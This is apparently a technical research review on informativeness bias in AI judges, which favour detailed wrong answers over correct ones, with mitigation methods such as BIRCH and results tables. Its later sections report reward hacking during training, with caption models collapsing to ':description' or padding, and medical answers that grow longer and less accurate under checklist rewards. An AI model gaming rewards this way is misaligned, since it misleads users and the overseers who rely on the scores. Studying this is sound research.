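The best available rates come from the tests described earlier. In the comparisons by Park and colleagues, two small judges contradicted their own correct reading of the image about 15% of the time, and Cai and colleagues found similar contradictions on easy questions. But the judges in these tests did not have to choose between a correct answer and a more detailed wrong one, which is the choice that defines informativeness bias. Nobody appears to have measured how often judges contradict their own reading when they face that choice.

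Khan and colleagues checked whether judges detect errors that their verdicts don't reflect. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash to flag any mention of a mistake in their Gemini judge's explanations. Counting these mentions as detections improved the results only slightly, and less for pairs than for single answers, so in most of the cases this judge missed, its explanation did not mention the error.

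## Methods for reducing the bias

GPT-4o read the heading in the open book correctly when asked directly, but got it wrong as a judge. One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then compare the candidates with its own answer. Zou and colleagues found that this was not enough, so they developed a second method that builds the reference answer from the candidate answers. Other researchers have changed the judge's training, the material it sees or the wording of its prompt. They did not measure informativeness bias, so their results provide only indirect evidence about it.

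### The judge's own answer as a reference

Zou and colleagues call the simpler method Standard Ref. The judge first sees only the image and the question, and writes a "clear, concise answer". It then also sees the two candidates and picks a winner, using its own answer as a reference. In the cat example, Phi-4-multimodal's reference mentions a black laptop, and with that reference in the prompt, the model rejects the candidate that calls the laptop silver.

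On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the method lowered GPT-4o's IB from 59.0 to 48.9, but it also lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%. Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on correctness-driven pairs and fell by 4.6 points on informativeness-driven pairs. Nearly half of the fall in IB therefore came from new mistakes on pairs where the more detailed answer was the better one. By these figures, the method would raise GPT-4o's accuracy only if more than about 46% of the pairs were correctness-driven.

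One of the new mistakes involves a question about what the red street signs in a photograph mean. Answer A says that they are "No Entry" signs, so vehicles may not enter the street. Answer B also says that vehicles may not enter, and adds that the signs stand at the beginning of the street, where approaching drivers can see them. The annotators preferred Answer B. GPT-4o's own answer described the signs but not their position, and as a judge it rejected Answer B for "speculative details" that it considered unsupported by the image. The image was still in the prompt, but GPT-4o apparently treated a detail missing from its reference as missing from the photograph. Gemini-2.5-Flash made the same mistake with the charging cable in the Volkswagen example.

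The method lowered accuracy for five of the eight judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge but raised it for six of the eight on VL-RewardBench, with changes between −2.9 and +1.9 points. Li and colleagues built most of VL-RewardBench from pairs that had misled small judges, so pairs decided by correctness may be more common there, which would favour a stricter judge.

The quality of a self-written reference also depends on the model that writes it. For text judges, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a model's ability to answer questions was only weakly correlated with its ability to judge answers, and that using its own answer as the reference strengthened the correlation. The stronger correlation makes it easier to choose a good judge, but a model that misreads an image will probably carry the mistake into its verdict.

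Judges do not always use references well. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references helped text judges only modestly unless the prompt explained how to use them. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges often depart from a reference that conflicts with their prior beliefs. This should happen less often when the judge wrote the reference.

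Zou and colleagues also tried having the judge write a caption of the image instead of an answer. The judge then has this caption in its prompt when it compares the candidates. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points for every judge. In the park example, the caption did not mention whether the bench showed a name, so the judge still accepted the invented name. A judge that writes a caption without the candidates in its prompt will often omit the detail on which they disagree. Zou and colleagues give no IB scores for this method.

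### BIRCH, step by step

Zou and colleagues' second method, BIRCH (Balanced Informativeness and CoRrectness with a Truthful AnCHor), gives the judge a reference, called the anchor, that covers the details in both candidates.

1. The judge corrects each candidate against the image. It fixes errors, removes claims that the image does not support and notes why it removed them. In the aircraft example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
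2. It merges the two corrected answers. Where both make the same point, it keeps the better version, judged by accuracy, detail and other qualities.
3. It compares the original candidates with the merged text, which the prompt describes as reliable and accurate, and gives a verdict.

The model performs the first two steps in a single response, so BIRCH needs one more call than ordinary judging. With LLaVA-OneVision on one GPU, this raised the time per pair from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. At that rate, judging all 7,756 pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge would take about 16 hours instead of 8.

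In the street-sign example, the anchor keeps the correct remark about the signs' position, and GPT-4o then chooses Answer B. The final prompt still contains the usual rubric, including depth and level of detail, so the method does not depend on telling the judge to give those criteria less weight.

### Results for eight judges

The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary judging and for BIRCH, with the gain in percentage points.

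| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | Gain | VL-RewardBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28 → 75.12 | 9.8 | 59.46 → 64.52 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.45 → 75.78 | 9.3 | 61.12 → 66.95 | 5.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.92 → 73.37 | 6.5 | 56.25 → 61.08 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35 → 71.17 | 5.8 | 56.01 → 60.01 | 4.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 67.63 → 73.37 | 5.7 | 57.55 → 61.49 | 3.9 |
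| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.19 → 63.11 | 3.9 | 54.72 → 57.45 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 → 59.48 | 3.3 | 44.76 → 47.32 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 → 61.54 | 2.6 | 48.83 → 52.03 | 3.2 |

Every judge improved on both benchmarks. Zou and colleagues give the smallest gain as 2.73 points, but two of their published gains are slightly smaller. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, five judges now beat the 68% that comes from always picking the more informative answer. Standard Ref and the caption method also require an extra call, so the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

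BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.3% to 90.1% on informativeness-driven pairs and from 26.3% to 45.3% on correctness-driven ones, which lowered its IB to 44.8. If the two subsets were the same size, its overall accuracy would be about 68%, compared with 56% for both ordinary judging and Standard Ref. But GPT-4o still scores below chance on the correctness-driven pairs. Of the five judges with published figures for the two subsets, only Gemini-2.5-Flash (52.0%) and Llama (50.7%) score above chance on those pairs.

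### Better checking or a weaker preference

The quantities $k$ (the share of pairs checked successfully) and $q$ (how often the judge picks the more informative answer among the rest) help show how each method lowers IB. The values in the table were calculated for this report from Zou and colleagues' accuracies on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge and method | IB | $k$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Standard Ref | 59.0 → 48.9 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.83 → 0.78 |
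| GPT-4o, BIRCH | 59.0 → 44.8 | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, BIRCH | 52.9 → 35.9 | 0.12 → 0.37 | 0.80 → 0.79 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, BIRCH | 47.1 → 36.7 | 0.14 → 0.29 | 0.77 → 0.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, BIRCH | 40.6 → 31.4 | 0.19 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, BIRCH | 29.5 → 27.5 | 0.08 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.66 |

For all five judges, BIRCH raises $k$ a good deal and changes $q$ by less than 0.02. IB falls because the judge relies on detail in fewer pairs, but in those pairs it favours detail as strongly as before. Standard Ref instead weakens GPT-4o's preference for detail but hardly improves its checking, which is why it lowers accuracy on a benchmark where the more informative answer is usually right.

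A higher $k$ could mean that BIRCH helps the judge find errors or that it makes the judge give them more weight, because the calculation treats errors the judge missed the same as errors it noticed but discounted.

Phi seems to have improved little because it is poor at correcting the candidates. Zou and colleagues instead attribute the small improvement to Phi's low initial bias, which left less to correct. But Phi was wrong on 61% of the correctness-driven pairs, so it had plenty of room to improve, and even with BIRCH its $k$ reached only 0.16.

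### How BIRCH fails

One failure came from an error in the anchor. GPT-4o was judging two answers to a question about how many likes the TikTok creator Charli D'Amelio had, according to a chart. Answer A gave the correct figure, 5,200 million, while Answer B said 5.2 million and described the chart. GPT-4o left the wrong figure in the anchor, then chose Answer B because it matched the anchor.

In the balloon example, the anchor correctly says that the balloon contains gas, probably helium, as Answer A does. GPT-4o still chose Answer B, which never mentions the contents, explaining that it "offers a more detailed description". The judge's preference for detail decided the verdict even though the anchor contained the information it needed. This fits the finding that BIRCH leaves $q$ unchanged.

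A third example, which Zou and colleagues present as a success, suggests a further risk. The question is which country is highlighted on a map of Oceania. Llama named New Zealand when it answered without seeing the candidates. After reading the more detailed candidate, which describes both Australia and New Zealand as highlighted, Llama wrote an anchor with both countries highlighted. The annotators had preferred that candidate, so the verdict counts as correct. But Llama's account of the map changed after it read the candidates, and this could also happen when the detailed candidate is wrong.

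To check the anchors more generally, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score them for correctness. Anchors by Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 4.38 and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, compared with 3.10 and 3.21 for the two original answers. The ordering is plausible, since the stronger model also gained more from BIRCH. However, an anchor combines the details of two answers, and GPT-5 may itself overrate the correctness of detailed texts.

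### Revising one answer instead of two

BIRCH resembles an earlier method for text judges. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) have a model pick one of the two answers at random and improve it, using the other as guidance that may contain mistakes. The improved answer then serves as the reference. They argue that a fixed reference works badly when a question has many good answers, because the judge marks down good answers that differ from it. In their tests on MT-Bench, references were more useful the more closely they resembled the answers being judged.

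The table gives GPT-4's accuracy as a judge on three sets of pairs. LLMBar is the set with adversarial pairs, designed to mislead judges.

| Reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5 | 67.7 | 79.9 | 76.4 |
| Revised candidate | 83.0 | 72.9 | 79.0 | 78.1 |

Using GPT-4's own answer helped most on the adversarial pairs but hurt results on AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests. Standard Ref had a similar effect on GPT-4o's accuracy on the two subsets. Using a revised candidate instead avoided the loss on AlpacaFarm and kept nearly all of the gain on LLMBar.

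The quality of the revision also matters. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge averaged 65.9% with Llama's revisions and 70.4% with GPT-4's. A stronger model might also write better anchors for weak VLM judges, but Zou and colleagues did not test this for BIRCH, in which each judge writes its own anchor.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduces verbosity bias, but they did not measure informativeness bias. Their reference also starts from only one candidate, so it may lack correct details that appear in the other. BIRCH avoids this by correcting both candidates and merging them.

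### Training on altered visual details

All these methods leave the judge unchanged, but Park and colleagues trained judges to notice visual errors. They created about 3,000 training examples, each with three answers to rank: a correct one, a copy with a wrong visual detail, and a copy with both a wrong visual detail and damaged reasoning.

During training, the judge produces several verdicts for each example. Each verdict earns a reward for how closely its ranking matches the intended order, which amounts to

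$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{3}$$

A perfect ranking earns 1 and a fully reversed one earns 0. A verdict in the wrong format also earns 0. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others for the same example:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes verdicts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four verdicts receive rewards of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, only the first has a positive $A_i$ (about 1.4). The reward does not depend on the kind of mistake, so a judge that ranks the visually wrong answer above the correct one gets 2/3, the same as a judge that only puts the two bad answers in the wrong order.

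The table shows how training changed Flex-Judge-VL-7B's verdicts on pairs that differ only in a visual detail.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Wrong, and also wrong when asked directly | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| Wrong, but right when asked directly | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Errors of the second kind fell by almost half, while errors of the first kind fell by less than a third. The training therefore seems to have improved the judge's use of visual information more than its perception. Reducing informativeness bias requires this sort of improvement, but the researchers tested the judge on pairs made in much the same way as the training pairs.

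The gains were much smaller on the ordinary pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge. With ties excluded, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for a second judge, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. A separate comparison suggests that the altered details account for little of this improvement. Flex-Judge's accuracy rose to 64.1% after training on 10,000 ordinary preference pairs, compared with 64.4% after training on the same number of examples with altered details, or 64.8% with the ranking reward.

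Park and colleagues used the same benchmark as Zou and colleagues but did not calculate IB. In their training examples, the answer altered to be visually wrong is about as detailed as the correct one. The judge learns to check answers against the image when they are similarly detailed, but it gets no practice in choosing a correct answer over a more detailed wrong one. Adding examples in which the wrong answer is more detailed would train this directly.

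### What the judge needs to see

A judge cannot check a claim against evidence it does not have. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much this matters for text judges by showing the same judge different material. In one test, three judges decided whether 1,100 claims were supported by their source documents. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faulty claims and accuracy on sound claims, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Access to the documents made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

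In another test, the researchers varied several inputs at once on 166 answers written from retrieved passages. Showing the judge those passages raised recall, the share of marked errors it found, by 0.322. The exact size of this gain is uncertain because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, and the prediction they had recorded beforehand failed. Telling the judge exactly what counted as an error did not help it find more errors, but it removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer.

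A reference answer is not always an adequate substitute for the source. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy on two tasks.

| The judge also sees | News summaries | Questions with one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| A correct reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

For news summaries, the reference alone did not help, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. With both texts, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, compared with 31% with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a good summary can include facts missing from the reference summary, which the judge then reports as unsupported. GPT-4o made the same mistake about the position of the street signs. The reference helped a great deal on questions with only one correct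 answer, where this error is much less likely.

These tests concern errors in single texts and do not measure IB. A VLM judge also has its source, the image, from the start. But the judge in these tests did almost as well with a small part of the source, and that finding may carry over. Given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its recall, with slightly more false complaints. BIRCH does something comparable for images, because its anchor describes the parts of the image that the candidates mention.

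### Prompt wording

Changing the prompt takes less work than writing an anchor or training a judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared three levels of prompt detail, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models from 2025 and 2026. The judges were given the verified answers and marked 600 responses to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect.

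Average accuracy was 96.5%, and more detailed prompts barely changed it, but they did change the kind of error. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. At the average rate of 21 errors in 600 verdicts, a judge would wrongly accept about 17 answers and wrongly reject about 4 with the shortest prompt, compared with about 11 and 10 with the longest. The detailed prompt mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other, as Cai and colleagues' instructions to be conservative or to solve the problem first also tended to do.

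The model mattered more than the prompt, and lower reasoning effort made no clear difference. But these judges only had to compare an answer with the correct one, which is much easier than checking it against an image. Most of the correct labels also came from agreement among the judges, which probably makes the accuracy figures somewhat too high.

The study does not measure IB, and its judges never choose between two answers. A more direct test would be to remove depth and level of detail from the rubric and recalculate IB. Wu and Aji's results suggest this could help, since GPT-4 favoured short correct answers over long flawed ones when it judged accuracy alone. Zou and colleagues kept the full rubric in all their methods, so their results do not show how much of the bias comes from asking for detail.

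### Changing the training data of reward models

A reward model usually has no judging prompt to rewrite, so researchers change its training data or its internal workings. Wang and colleagues kept the data and changed how much each preference pair counts. They began with an ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and examined many slightly different settings of its parameters. For each training pair $z$, they estimated

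$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the model's loss (a measure of its error) on part of RM-Bench, $\ell_z$ is its loss on the training pair, and $L$ is its average loss on the training data. Suppose that the settings that do unusually well on pair $z$ also do well on the hard cases, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Then $\chi_z$ is negative for those cases, and giving $z$ more weight should reduce the loss on them. The researchers calculated a weight for every pair that should improve the hard cases at the expense of the easy ones, and trained the model again.

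Accuracy on the hard cases rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on the easy cases fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A second version, which set separate targets for each type of task, had smaller effects on both, with 52.6% on the hard cases and 82.0% on the easy ones. It raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 27 billion parameters, so a developer could calculate them once and reuse them.

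### Editing neurons in reward models

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents a method that requires no retraining. It looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the question. When the reward model scores an answer, the method fixes those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values.

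The paper's opening example is close to informativeness bias. A long answer about why leaves change colour credits a made-up "autumn hormone", while a short answer gives the correct explanation. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.031 and the correct one at −3.047. After the edit, the false answer scored −3.125 and the correct one scored higher, at −3.063. Both differences are very small, and the results on RM-Bench show little overall effect.

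The next table shows $k$ and $q$ calculated from the RM-Bench scores, with easy cases in place of informativeness-driven pairs and hard cases in place of correctness-driven ones. Here $q$ measures a preference for the more elaborate answer, so it reflects length and formatting as well as information.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | $k$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 42.4 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
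| Reweighted, first version | 73.6 | 56.6 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Reweighted, second version | 82.0 | 52.6 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| FsfairX, unedited | 88.4 | 49.8 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Neurons edited | 89.0 | 49.0 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6 | 80.1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Reweighting mainly lowers $q$, the opposite of what BIRCH does. The reweighted judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it relies less on elaborateness when it fails to tell them apart. Editing the neurons had almost no effect on FsfairX, while a second reward model, GRM, gained 1.9 points on the hard cases and lost half a point on the easy ones.

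The last row is an older correction that Shinoda and colleagues included for comparison. It estimates how much of each score comes from length and subtracts that amount. Its results on the hard cases look excellent, but $q$ falls well below 0.5, so the model now favours the plainer answer. It would be less likely to choose an answer that invents an autumn hormone, but more likely to reject a correct explanation because it is long.

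## Effects on model rankings and on training

Developers usually combine thousands of a judge's verdicts to rank models, or use them as rewards to train models. Random mistakes mostly average out over many verdicts, but a preference for informative answers does not, because it pushes the verdicts in the same direction.

### An invented answer against an admission

Suppose two systems answer 100 questions whose images do not contain the answer, like the one about the park bench. One system always admits this, and the other always invents a specific answer. If people always prefer the admission, all 100 pairs are correctness-driven. GPT-4o picked the wrong answer in 73.7% of the correctness-driven pairs that Zou and colleagues took from MLLM-as-a-Judge. At that rate, the system that invents answers would win about 74 of the 100 comparisons, a lead of about 179 Elo points.

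The 73.7% is an average over many kinds of pairs, so the rate for unanswerable questions may differ. In the OffsetBias pairs where the user forgot to attach a text, GPT-4o chose the invented summary only half the time, which would mean 50 wins. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's error rate on correctness-driven pairs falls to 54.7%, or about 55 wins. Even 50 wins would be a poor result, because it would put a system that is always wrong level with an accurate one.

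### How often such questions occur

Most tests contain only some unanswerable questions. Let $u$ be their share, and let $w$ be the share of the remaining comparisons that the careful system wins. According to the judge, its overall win rate is

$$W = w(1-u) + 0.263\,u$$

Suppose that the careful system is slightly better on ordinary questions, with $w = 0.55$, and that people and the judge agree on this.

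| Share of unanswerable questions | Careful system's win rate, by GPT-4o | By people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 10% | 52.1% | 59.5% |
| 20% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 40.7% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 26.3% | 100% |

The order of the two systems reverses once about 17% of the questions are unanswerable. The reversal would come at about 30% if the careful system won 60% of the ordinary comparisons, and at about 8% if it won 52%. The bias is therefore most likely to reverse the order of systems that are otherwise nearly equal. If both systems invent answers equally often, neither gains much from the bias.

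Nobody appears to have measured how far informativeness bias shifts a real leaderboard. The closest evidence is that GPT-4 had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval when its prompt asked for detail, but people also tended to prefer those answers.

### Judges as rewards for captions

Ranking models with a biased judge leaves their answers unchanged, but reinforcement learning makes answers with higher rewards more likely. An invented detail that is rare at first can therefore become common if the judge rewards it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model's reward rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure.

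*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small VLMs to write image captions, with a VLM judge supplying the reward. One judge, UnifiedReward, favoured short captions, probably because its training data contained many of them. The captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". Another judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured long captions, and the model trained with it learned to write long passages unrelated to the image.

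This is direct evidence that a judge's preference can pass into the model it trains. It is weaker evidence about false details, because the researchers measured how well a text-only model could answer questions about the image from the caption. A false detail counts against a caption only if it leads to a wrong answer. Training with the judge that preferred long captions raised the average score from 39.9 to 42.5, while training with the other judge lowered it to 38.4.

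Reward models can learn to prefer either longer or shorter answers from their training data. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that the preferred answer is longer in 67.8% of pairs in one multimodal preference dataset, but in only 31.5% of pairs in another. The makers of the second dataset created the rejected answers by adding hallucinations.

### Giving the reward model facts about the image

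*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to stop a reward model from favouring invented detail. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a reward model. The researchers collected 10,000 preferences between answers from LLaVA. They told annotators to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer had any.

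The reward model still missed hallucinations, even though its training labels prioritized accuracy. To address this, Fact-RLHF also gives the reward model facts about the image as text, usually five human-written captions or, for some questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. The model can then check a claim against the text as well as the image.

The table compares three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality relative to GPT-4's answers. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and GPT-4 rates the replies using a human-written answer and a list of the image's contents.

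| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF improved general quality by 7 points without reducing hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model earning rewards with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Fact-RLHF improved both scores, but it also penalises length and wrong answers to questions with a known solution, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the captions.

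One of the paper's examples of a more helpful answer resembles the invented park name. Asked where a photograph was taken, the trained model names George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claims that a large sign gives the airport's name. The reference answer mentions only the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and Houston has two major airports, so the model may have guessed. In another example, the same model correctly handles a false premise. Asked for the gender of a motorcycle's rider, it replies that the image shows only a parked motorcycle.

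### Rubrics that reward completeness

The best measurements of whether training makes answers more complete and less accurate come from text models trained with rubric-based rewards. The rubric is a checklist written for each question. A judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, using GPT-OSS-120B to check its answers against checklists. Three stronger models then rated the answers from before and after training on a scale of 1 to 7, without seeing the checklists.

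| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The checklists explain much of this difference, because about 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, while less than 4% requires the judge to verify that the content is correct.

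The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the checklist tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.18), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (correlation −0.03). The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations do not establish the cause.

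Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, provide stronger evidence by changing the reward. They trained the same base model on medical questions and measured recall, the weighted share of checklist items met, and precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Their reward, FORK, combines the two:

$$R_{\text{FORK}} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

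This value is close to zero if either quantity is close to zero, so a model cannot make up for very low precision by covering more items. GPT-5.4 produced the win rates below by comparing each model with the untrained one.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Checklist only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Checklist plus two general items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
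| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general items required the answer to be factually correct and free of padding. They barely helped, probably because the checklist had many other items. The fall in precision reflects padding as well as factual errors, so it overstates the loss of accuracy. However, FORK scored 0.76 points higher than the checklist rewards on a separate 7-point scale for factual correctness, so the choice of reward does affect accuracy.

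In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the checklist reward, without any training. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on this reward raised checklist coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria measure whether the advice is appropriate, which is broader than factual accuracy.

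Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the lost score, so length was not the main problem. The harm also depends on the subject. In creative writing, judges without a checklist almost always preferred the trained model, perhaps because extra detail is less likely to be wrong or dangerous there.

### From judge errors to false details

In these experiments, the checklist favours extra content, so even a judge that applies it perfectly can reward worse answers. To see the effect of the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and kept the other settings the same. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points, versus 0.95 with the stronger judge, and factual correctness also fell more.

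This comparison measures a causal effect of judge errors on accuracy, but with only one training run per judge. The judge marks items on a checklist instead of choosing between two answers, so its errors are not quite informativeness bias, though some are related to it. In about a fifth of the wrongly credited items across all the main runs, the judge accepted an answer for covering the right topic without verifying the specific claim.

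The link is less certain for VLMs. According to *VCap* (2026), a judge cannot penalise an error it cannot perceive, so its blind spots become a hidden source of hallucination. This is plausible, but the model being trained also has to make such errors often enough for the judge to reward them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that longer captions contain more hallucinations, but notes that no one has cleanly tested training a VLM with a reward based only on length.

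The available measurements for captions show a small effect on correctness. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model that Xing and colleagues had trained with their preferred reward, which counts how many questions a text-only model can answer from the caption. Coverage was 5.3 points higher than for the original model, but correctness was 0.9 points lower. In *CCCaption*'s own experiments, rewarding completeness alone raised correctness by 1.3 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.4 on another. The paper also reports a marked fall in correctness late in training, so the result may depend on when training stops.

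None of these caption rewards came from a judge with a known informativeness bias score. Researchers could test the link directly by training two copies of the same VLM with judges that differ in informativeness bias but are otherwise similar, then counting the false details in each copy's answers, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Rewarding factual precision

A reward for accuracy has its own loopholes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give long factual answers. Their reward uses an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and compares each with web search results. If $F$ of the $T$ claims have support, the reward is

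$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if an LLM judge prefers the answer over a reference model's, which discourages irrelevant answers. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o determined the win rates against the original model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
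|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded for precision alone, the model made more supported claims than before and did not give the shorter, less detailed answers that Chen and colleagues warn about. Its win rate fell because some of these claims were irrelevant, and adding the detail reward made this worse. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that it knew little about him and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

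The relevance term solved most of the problem. The main model's reward uses precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail, and the model still makes 23% more supported claims than the original. Putting a high weight on detail produced many more correct claims but also more unsupported ones, and the win rate fell below 50% again.

The formula may explain why the answers did not shrink. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also means that one supported claim scores only 0.5, while ten score 0.91. An admission that makes no checkable claim scores 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. For a question like the one about the park bench, the precision term therefore gives the model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. Only the relevance term can favour the admission, and that term depends on an LLM judge that may prefer the invented answer.

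### Answers that leave too much out

Selecting for precision can make answers less useful. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each prompt and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. An answer that makes only one claim has perfect precision if that claim is supported, so selecting for precision favours answers that make fewer claims.

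Tang and colleagues found the same risk in captions. They split each caption into claims and rewarded the model for claims that a VLM judged consistent with the image. The table shows the results on OCRBench, a benchmark of images containing text.

| Reward | Coverage | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Correctness only | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Completeness only | 47.9 | 81.9 |
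| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone raised correctness by 1.2 points but lowered coverage by 9.7 points. On ChartQA, a chart benchmark, the same reward raised correctness by 3.6 points without lowering coverage.

This loss can go unnoticed in evaluation, since Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. They recommend using it together with LLaVA-Bench, which also measures helpfulness. A model that always replied that the image was unclear would avoid inventing a park name but would also fail to identify the Volkswagen. In Tang and colleagues' tests, rewarding both qualities avoided most of this trade-off. It produced the highest coverage on both benchmarks and higher correctness than before training.
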